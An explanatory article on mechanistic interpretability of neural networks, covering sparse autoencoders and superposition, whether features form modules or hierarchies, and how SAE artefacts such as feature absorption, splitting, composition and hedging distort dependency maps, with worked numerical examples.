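# Hierarchy and modules among the features of neural networks

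## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Most of this work concerns language models, and it usually studies features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this code contains an error". Since 2023 the standard tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that breaks the original network's internal state into a long list of components. Researchers usually study these components one at a time. Some argue that features are also organised in ways that a list leaves out. They describe hierarchies, in which specific features sit under general ones, and modules, which are groups of features more closely tied to one another than to the rest. Whether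 they are right depends a good deal on what the SAE's components are.

### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, computes a list of numbers called activations for each token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small model with a layer of 512 neurons, each holding one of these numbers. A token's activations in that layer therefore form a vector, a point in 512-dimensional space.

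Interpreting such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they look for features in directions that span many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives each feature $i$ a direction $W_i$. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. A classic earlier example is word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", as though the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. A feature may be a complicated function of the text, but the activations are a linear function of the features.

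A feature is harder to define than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this would admit oddities such as "cat plus car". They also considered restricting the term to properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a network had learned and people had not yet discovered. They settled loosely on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

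### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that neural networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for just $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

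Because the directions overlap in superposition, one active feature also looks like a faint trace of several others, and the network has to filter out this interference or work despite it. If only a few features are active on any one input, collisions are rare and representing more features is worth the interference. This does not always hold for every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features in the toy set-up equal importance, distinguishes a partial phase, in which some features still go unrepresented, from a full phase, in which each has its own direction. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the toy set-up's behaviour carries over to real networks, where nobody knows the true features in advance.

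### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind it: networks compute features from their input, each feature is a one-dimensional direction, features combine by addition, and only a small share of them are active at once. If these assumptions hold, a method that looks for a large set of directions, with few in use at a time, may find the features without anyone naming them beforehand. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*) and Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to language models at about the same time.

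The SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f(x)$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is the activation of one latent, and the function ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so that most latents are off. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to make this loss small:

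$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The decoder vectors must have a fixed length, or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise the SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small, without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match.

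Later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents active for each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested this design on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses $k = 64$. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 models, penalizing the number of active latents instead of their summed strength. The average of this number over inputs is called L0.

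A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. Let an SAE have three latents, with these vectors as both its decoder vectors and the rows of its encoder, and no bias terms. On a token where only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns the negatives into zeros, and the decoder returns $2d_1 = (2, 0)$. The reconstruction is perfect, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

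When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2, the activation is $(1, 1.73)$ and the encoder computes 1, 1 and −2. Interference between the two features has halved their readings from 2 to 1, so the decoder returns $(0.5, 0.87)$, half the original activation. The squared error is 1 and the loss is 1.2.

### Features and latents

The literature often uses "feature" both for what the network represents and for a unit of the SAE. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. It defines a latent as a learned component with an encoder and a decoder side. A feature is a property of the model that a latent may capture, so a latent is an estimate that can be wrong.

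The toy case shows one way an SAE can go wrong. Suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together. A better encoder could recover both at their true strength, with no error and a penalty of 0.4. But a fourth latent with decoder vector $(0.5, 0.87)$ could rebuild the same activation alone, at strength 2, with latents 1 and 2 inactive and a penalty of only 0.2. A latent for the combination therefore gives a lower loss, although the network by construction has no such feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same incentive in real SAEs and two related distortions: feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one, and feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive where a specific one has replaced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features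 that always occur together, so an SAE does not reveal a unique set of features.

Another worry is that a latent may describe the text but have nothing to do with the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues raised this concern because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the network does with them. To address it, they tested the effects of a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and had little other effect. In a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, they found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. This is good evidence for this latent, which they had picked partly because it was easy to test. They stayed agnostic about whether networks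 in general are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

A convincing label for a feature is much weaker evidence than an effect on the network's behavior. A transformer with random weights has learned no features, yet *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that labels for such a transformer score about as well as labels for a trained one.

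An SAE can also lack latents for some of a model's features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The SAE may still represent something that has no latent of its own, because several latents can specify it together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

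### Measuring and editing latents

Dictionary size is the number of latents in an SAE. Li and colleagues used about 16,000, He and colleagues 16,000 and 65,000, and Templeton and colleagues roughly 1, 4 and 34 million. In the 34-million-latent SAE, 65% of the latents never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, so dictionary size can overstate how many latents are in use.

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. The SAE that Li and colleagues used had an L0 of 41, so its average latent was active on about one token in 400. Density varies widely between latents, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about those that are active on more than 10% of tokens.

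The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. But cosine similarity does not determine whether two latents are active together. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two latents can have the same decoder vector and never be active on the same input, and that two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors can be active in perfect proportion, even when the SAEs reconstruct every activation without error. Anyone who claims that two latents are close therefore has to say which measure they are using.

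Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero and measures what changes downstream. Because an SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) first computes the reconstruction error on the unedited input and holds it fixed, so that inserting the SAE does not itself change the output. Amplification sets the activation above its normal value. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they held a latent for code errors at three times its maximum on a program without a bug, the model produced an error message.

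### A list without connections

Most work with SAEs assumes that researchers can label, count and edit latents one by one. Labelling, at least, takes little effort. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activate it most strongly. This method labelled 99% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and the remaining 1% had never been active.

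The assumption partly fails for the Arabic-script latent. This latent is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent is active in exactly those places. A third is active on the first token of characters that the model splits into two tokens. Ablating the first latent would therefore remove only part of the model's representation of Arabic script, and the list of latents doesn't show which others to ablate. The number of latents on a subject also depends as much on dictionary size as on the model. The smallest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven.

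Scale makes this worse. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, and *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that suites of this kind contain millions of latents that need descriptions. Templeton and colleagues called exploring so many latents an important open problem. Restricting attention to a single input still leaves many to examine. In the experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example received a nonzero score for their influence on the output.

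Even a complete and accurate set of labels would not show which latents can substitute for each other, which are special cases of others, or which act together on the output. Finding these relations means comparing latents with each other, and even a modest dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs to check. A dependency map records the relations as a graph, with latents as nodes and a stated kind of dependence as edges. Because the nodes are latents, any mismatch between latents and features carries over to the map.

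## What it would mean for features to form modules

An edge in a dependency map can stand for any of at least six relations between two features, and groups based on one relation may not match groups based on another. The claim that features form modules also has several versions, ranging from a weak one that is nearly certain to be true to a strong one that is hard to test.

### Six relations between features

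For each relation, the table lists a pair of features that has it, along with another relation that the pair lacks. The pairs are hypothetical.

| Relation | Meaning | A pair that has it | What the pair lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | Both are active on the same input more often than chance predicts | "mentions flour" and "mentions an oven", both common in recipes | Conditional dependence, if "is a recipe" explains the whole overlap |
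| Conditional dependence | One still helps to predict the other, given all the other features | "starts a sentence" and "is a proper noun", given "has a capital letter" | Co-activation, if they coincide no more often than chance |
| Implication | One is present only when the other is | "is the word Paris" and "begins with P" | Shared downstream effects, if one matters for geography and the other for spelling |
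| Similar directions | Their directions have a high cosine similarity | "is the word January" and "is the word February" | Co-activation, since no token is both words |
| Shared upstream causes | Changing one earlier feature changes both | "a German noun comes next" and "a German verb comes next", which both depend on "is German text" | Co-activation, since they are rarely active on the same token |
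| Shared downstream effects | Both change the output in the same way | "asks for the capital of France" and "asks where the Eiffel Tower is", which both favor "Paris" | Shared upstream causes, if the network recognizes the two questions separately |

The capital-letter example shows that conditioning can add edges as well as remove them. Across all words, starting a sentence and being a proper noun may be unrelated. But a capitalized word in the middle of a sentence is very likely a proper noun, so the two are dependent among capitalized words.

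Implication, the relation between a child and its parent, is the only one of the six relations that runs in one direction. It is also easy to satisfy trivially, because if a feature is active on almost every token, nearly every other feature implies it, whether or not the two are related.

In genetics, the counterpart of a shared upstream cause is co-regulation, in which the same mechanism controls several genes. One such mechanism is a transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA. Geneticists usually measure co-expression, meaning that two genes are active in the same samples. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, list several causes of co-expression besides a common transcription factor, including temperature, age and laboratory conditions. In a language model, the text can be a similar outside cause. Two features may be active on the same passages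 because those passages have both of the properties the features represent, even if the network computes each feature from different words. To show a common cause inside the network, researchers have to change the earlier feature and check that both later ones respond.

Co-activation can also make directions similar, to a degree that depends on the network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. They found that overlap between directions, which can cause harmful interference, can also help when words often occur together. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" strengthens the signal for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The months of the year formed a circle. Words formed clusters by meaning when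 the autoencoder had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they reappeared when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The text was the same each time, so a map of directions partly reflects how tightly the network has to compress its features.

For SAE latents, the decoder vector is an even less reliable guide to the other relations. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two latents in different layers can have similar decoder vectors without either affecting the other, and that two latents can together activate a later latent even when each has low similarity to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that an SAE can learn the correct decoder vector for a feature while its encoder almost never activates the corresponding latent, because only a limited number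 of latents can be active at once and others take those places.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested whether different relations produce the same groups. They trained 249 small networks to recognize handwritten digits and grouped the neurons in each hidden layer by eight measures of similarity. Four "upstream" measures compared how neurons varied across images or responded to changes in the pixels, and four "downstream" measures compared how changes in the neurons affected the network's output or error. Measures of the same type mostly agreed on the groups, but upstream and downstream measures hardly agreed. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight to be consistent.

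The upstream measures combine co-activation with something closer to shared causes, so the experiment does not separate all six relations. It also used neurons in image classifiers, and language-model latents may behave differently. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that latents that are active together also act together on the output.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that latents are dependent, meaning that some are active together more or less often than they would be by chance. Researchers can test this by shuffling each latent's activations separately across inputs, which breaks any link between latents. If the co-activation counts stayed about the same, the claim would be false. That result is very unlikely for language, because the properties of a text are related. Recipes mention both flour and ovens, for example, and any accurate record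 of the words would show them occurring together. Researchers therefore learn little about how a model works from finding dependence.

A stronger version is that the dependence is sparse and modular, meaning that most pairs of latents have no edge and the remaining edges are concentrated within groups. The groups should also reappear in a new sample of text and be more distinct than the groups in a suitable random graph. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* reports sparse, stable and modular graphs for the Gemma Scope SAEs, using a form of conditional dependence. Some of this structure appeared in both general web text and biology text, and some appeared in only one. This is evidence for modules among latents, but a stable module could still correspond to a topic in the text.

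The strongest version of the claim is that the model computes with modules as units. If so, ablating a module should disrupt a particular function and leave others mostly intact, and should do so more selectively than ablating a random group of latents of similar size and activity. The module should also perform that function on texts other than those used to find it. The claim would fail for a proposed module if its members had unrelated effects, even if they often activated together. For example, features for flour and ovens could form a stable module on a map of co-activation while the model used them for entirely different predictions.

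### Modularity and its null model

Network scientists measure how well a division into groups fits a graph with a score called modularity:

$$Q = \sum_{\text{groups}} \left[\frac{L}{m} - \left(\frac{d}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of edges inside a group, $m$ is the number of edges in the whole graph, and $d$ is the group's total degree, which is the sum of the number of edges at each of its nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is the expected share if the edges connected nodes at random. The graph has $2m$ edge ends and the group has $d$ of them, so a random edge has both ends in the group with probability about $(d/2m)^2$.

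Take two triangles joined by one edge. The graph has seven edges. If each triangle is a group, it has three internal edges and a total degree of $2 + 2 + 3 = 7$, so it contributes

$$\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2 = 0.179$$

The two groups together give $Q = 0.357$. Putting all six nodes in one group gives $Q = 0$. Moving the node at one end of the connecting edge into the other triangle's group lowers $Q$ to 0.122, so the division that looks natural has the highest score of the three.

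A positive score does not show that a graph has real modules, because people usually search for the division with the highest $Q$. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that this search can find a high score even in a graph with no built-in groups. In a graph of 200 nodes where each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, an average division into seven equal groups has about eight edges inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that there is typically one with about 36 edges inside each group. Their formula gives that division a modularity of about 0.49, higher than the two triangles' score.

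A map's modularity therefore has to be compared with the score expected under a null model, which lacks the structure in question. The simplest way is to generate many random graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges, search each for its best division, and compare their scores with the map's. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* estimates the modularity of random graphs in which some nodes have many more edges than others. Such uneven edge counts matter for latents because latents differ so much in activation density.

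Even a random graph with matching degrees may be too weak a baseline. If latents A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Maps based on correlation therefore tend to contain triangles for mathematical reasons alone. Lange and colleagues also doubted whether the usual null model suits groups of neurons with similar functions. In their experiments, the strongest influence on $Q$ was dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. It raised $Q$ by making neurons near-copies of each other, which is different from dividing a task into parts.

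### Why a hierarchy might be expected

Modules don't have to contain smaller modules, so evidence for modules isn't evidence for a hierarchy. The theoretical reason to expect a hierarchy comes from how networks learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a deep linear network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. It receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as "can fly". A single layer of weights could produce the same outputs, but two layers learn them differently because how fast each layer changes depends on the other.

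Saxe and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the correlations between items and properties. This breaks them into separate patterns, each of which links a distinction between items to a set of properties. A pattern's singular value $s$ measures its strength in the data. If the weights start small, so that each pattern has an initial strength of $\varepsilon$, the time the network takes to learn a pattern is approximately

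$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Stronger patterns are learned sooner.

An extended version of their example shows why deep networks tend to learn broad distinctions first. Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Up to a common scale, the singular value is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for the distinction between animals and plants, and 1 for the distinction between the canary and the salmon. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the deep network learns the broad distinction in about $3.0\tau$ and the fine one in about $4.6\tau$. A network with one layer takes $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$, so it learns the broad distinction slightly later (about $5.2\tau$) than the fine one (about $4.6\tau$).

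Saxe and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for a large class of tree-structured data. In their model, properties pass down the branches of a tree and occasionally change on the way. Broader distinctions then have larger singular values, and a deep network learns them first.

The result explains how a hierarchy in the data can shape what a network learns, but it does not show that a trained language model has parent and child features. In the theory, the distinction between animals and plants is a single axis with animals at one end and plants at the other, not an "animal" feature with a separate "bird" feature beneath it. The theory also predicts other structures from other data, such as clusters, rings and grids. Even among living things, a property like being male or female does not follow the branches of the tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from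 Word Co-occurrence* (2026) likewise attributes hierarchical geometry in language models to patterns in the text.

A method that can only produce trees will make any data look hierarchical. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) avoided this in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* by searching over all possible graphs, with a penalty for each edge. On artificial data with a known structure, their method recovered both a ring and a tree in all ten runs, although nothing in it specified either shape. They also argued that no single tree can fully capture how people think about animals, because habitat, size and whether an animal is a predator all link distant branches. A sparse map of features may therefore be well organized without being a hierarchy.

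### Modules in the weights

Before SAEs became the standard tool, researchers looked for modules in the connections between neurons. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) turned image classifiers into graphs. The nodes were neurons or, in convolutional networks, groups of neurons called channels, and the strength of each edge was the absolute size of the weights. They divided each graph into 12 groups and scored the division by its normalized cut, which is the total strength of the edges leaving each group divided by that group's total degree, summed over the groups. Lower scores mean more distinct groups. The score for the two triangles is $1/7 + 1/7 \approx 0.29$.

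The null model was the same network with the weights shuffled within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. In most trained networks, the groups were more distinct than in untrained ones. Compared with their shuffled versions, small convolutional networks gave mixed results, while large ones trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reliably scored better than 99 of 100.

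Filan and colleagues also tested whether networks form more distinct groups when their task can be split into separate parts. Some networks received two images side by side and had to add their class numbers, which allows each image to be processed independently. Relative to shuffled weights, these networks had more distinct groups than networks given two images of the same class. This links the groups to the task but doesn't show what any one group does.

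Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function instead. They froze a trained network, learned which weights they could remove while it still performed one chosen task, and treated the remaining weights as the module for that task. They looked for specialization, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the same function uses the same weights each time.

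Csordás and colleagues found some specialization but little reuse. In networks that could either add or multiply two numbers, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than near the input and output. In another experiment, they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers. When they removed the weights that a simple feedforward network needed for the first pair, its accuracy fell to 20% on that pair but remained at 94% on the second, so the network had essentially learned addition twice. This counts against the idea that networks naturally develop one reusable module for each function, even in a task where the same module seems usable for both pairs.

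Parameter decomposition continues this work by looking for parts that may be spread across many weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training stores them there, whereas features found in activations can split.

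In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the model into subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. For each input, their method estimates which subcomponents the model needs. It trains the decomposition so that removing any combination of the others changes the model's output little, even when the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible. This is a much stricter test than removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once.

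The resulting subcomponents were about as interpretable as the latents of transcoders (SAE-like networks that learn to reproduce a layer's computation) and showed less feature splitting. In attention layers, which move information between tokens, they typically spanned several attention heads, the parallel units that designers divide the layer into. The model's functional parts therefore did not match the divisions in its architecture.

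This is good evidence that a small language model uses only some of its parts on each input, but weaker evidence that it has modules made of several parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that networks are modular in the sense that they use different mechanisms on different inputs. They also developed a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

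## How sparse autoencoders distort hierarchical features

Mismatches between latents and features are systematic. The loss that trains an SAE can favor latents that hide a real dependence between two features, or latents that look related when the features are not. Parent and child features are especially prone to these mismatches. A child is never present without its parent, so one latent can represent both.

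### A worked example of absorption

Let a parent feature have direction $p$ and a child feature have direction $c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The parent is present on 25% of inputs. The child is present on 5%, always with the parent. Each has strength 1 when present, so the activation vector is $p$ on 20% of inputs, $p + c$ on 5%, and zero on the other 75%.

The faithful solution has one latent for each feature, with decoder vectors $p$ and $c$. The parent latent is active on 25% of inputs and the child latent on 5%, each at strength 1. The average summed activation, called L1, is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$, and L0 is also 0.30.

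If the child latent's decoder vector is instead $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1, the child latent can reconstruct $p + c$ by itself when both features are present. Its activation is then $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, and the parent latent can be inactive. L1 falls to $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.414 = 0.271$ and L0 falls to 0.25. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so a penalty on either L1 or L0 favors the second.

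A linear encoder can produce these activations. An encoder row of $p - c$ gives the parent latent an activation of 1 on the input $p$ and 0 on the input $p + c$. An encoder row of $\sqrt{2}\,c$ gives the child latent activations of 0 and 1.414 on the same two inputs. The parent latent now detects "parent without child", although its decoder vector is still exactly $p$.

| | Faithful solution | Absorbed solution |
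|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the parent latent is active, given that the child latent is | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation between the two latents being active | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Cosine similarity of the decoder vectors | 0 | 0.71 |

In a co-activation map, the edge between the parent and child latents disappears or becomes slightly negative. A search for implications between latents rejects the pair because the two are never active together. A map based on similar directions gains a strong edge between them, although the features themselves are perpendicular.

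The absorbed solution is also easy to reach by gradual training. Suppose the child latent's decoder vector points along $c + \delta p$, and the parent latent supplies the remaining $1 - \delta$ of the parent direction. L1 is then

$$0.20 + 0.05\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right)$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so every small step toward absorption lowers the loss. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved a similar result. In their proof, the child latent's decoder vector may grow longer than 1, which makes the saving larger and brings L1 down to 0.25.

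### Absorption in toy data and language models

Chanin and colleagues also tested whether training finds this solution. They generated data from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features could occur only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

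Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied between inputs, the parent latent was sometimes weakly active alongside the child latent. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 instead of 1, and with the parent at 0.75 it was zero. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a strict hierarchy.

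For language models, Chanin and colleagues used a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word. They studied Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the first letter from the model's activations. In one SAE at layer 3, a latent was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active on it instead. This second latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent usually does.

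Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter much more than ablating any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector. This is strong evidence that the latent carried the parent feature and that the model used it.

To count such cases, they looked for tokens where the probe was correct, no latent identified with that letter activated, and one other latent aligned with the probe had a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It also appeared in SAEs they trained on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

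The count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The researchers chose the thresholds for the count by inspecting examples, and the method works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. The experiment shows that absorption occurs for spelling, but first letters are an unusual kind of parent, and it does not measure how common absorption is for hierarchies of meaning, such as animals and dogs.

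### Splitting and composition

In feature splitting, narrower latents replace the parent latent altogether. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines these latents as together covering roughly the same inputs as the parent, with little overlap. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l.

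Splitting can be the end point of absorption. In the worked example, the parent latent is still needed for the 20% of inputs where the parent is present without the child. If other children covered all of those inputs, and each had its own latent pointing in the direction of the sum of that child and the parent, the parent latent would never be active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of separate latents for commas, periods and question marks with no latent for punctuation in general, although punctuation may be the category that matters for the model's behavior.

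A map built from a fully split dictionary has no node for the parent. If the children never occur together, the map also has no positive co-activation edges between them. Only the children's decoder vectors still show that they are related. Two children that share a parent have decoder vectors $(p + c_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p + c_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 when $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are perpendicular.

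Splitting happens when the dictionary has room for the narrower latents and there is enough pressure toward sparsity. Chanin and colleagues measured splitting by checking whether adding one more latent to a classifier made it clearly better at recognizing a letter, and found more splitting at lower L0. They did not think splitting was necessarily a problem, because the split latents are still easy to identify, and two latents for the letter L may be more useful than one.

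In composition, a single latent represents a combination of features, such as "red triangle". This doesn't require a hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent every colored shape by activating two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and activate only one at a time. If the six color and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41.

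The saving is the same whether or not color and shape are independent, but composition needs spare latents. With ten colors and ten shapes, the SAE would need 100 latents instead of 20. The SAE in the toy experiment had only four latents, which may be why it did not combine the four independent features.

Composition can also make a hierarchy appear where there is none. No two of the nine latents activate together, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the four others that share its color or its shape. A method that builds a tree from these similarities could equally well put color above shape or shape above color.

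### Hedging

Absorption, splitting and composition all reduce the number of active latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes hedging to the reconstruction error instead. Hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and the missing features are correlated with those it represents.

If an SAE has only one latent for the parent and child in the worked example, it can lower its average error by spreading the error over both features. A latent with direction $p$ reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child completely, so the average squared error is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$. With direction $p + 0.24c$, the reconstruction is slightly wrong whenever the parent is present, but the average squared error falls to 0.038.

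Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on two features with these same frequencies. When the second feature was a child of the first, the latent included the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength, and increasing the sparsity penalty did not remove it. When the features were correlated but not hierarchical, the latent gained a positive component of the second feature, but a high enough penalty could prevent this. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent gained a negative component of the second. When they were independent, the latent represented the first feature correctly.

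To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should shift along the new latent's direction. The researchers subtracted the shift expected along random directions and compared the result with that of an SAE given the same extra training without new latents. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present in those with 65,536.

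In one case, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for these links and for other purposes. This looks like a parent feature's latent losing part of a child feature's direction.

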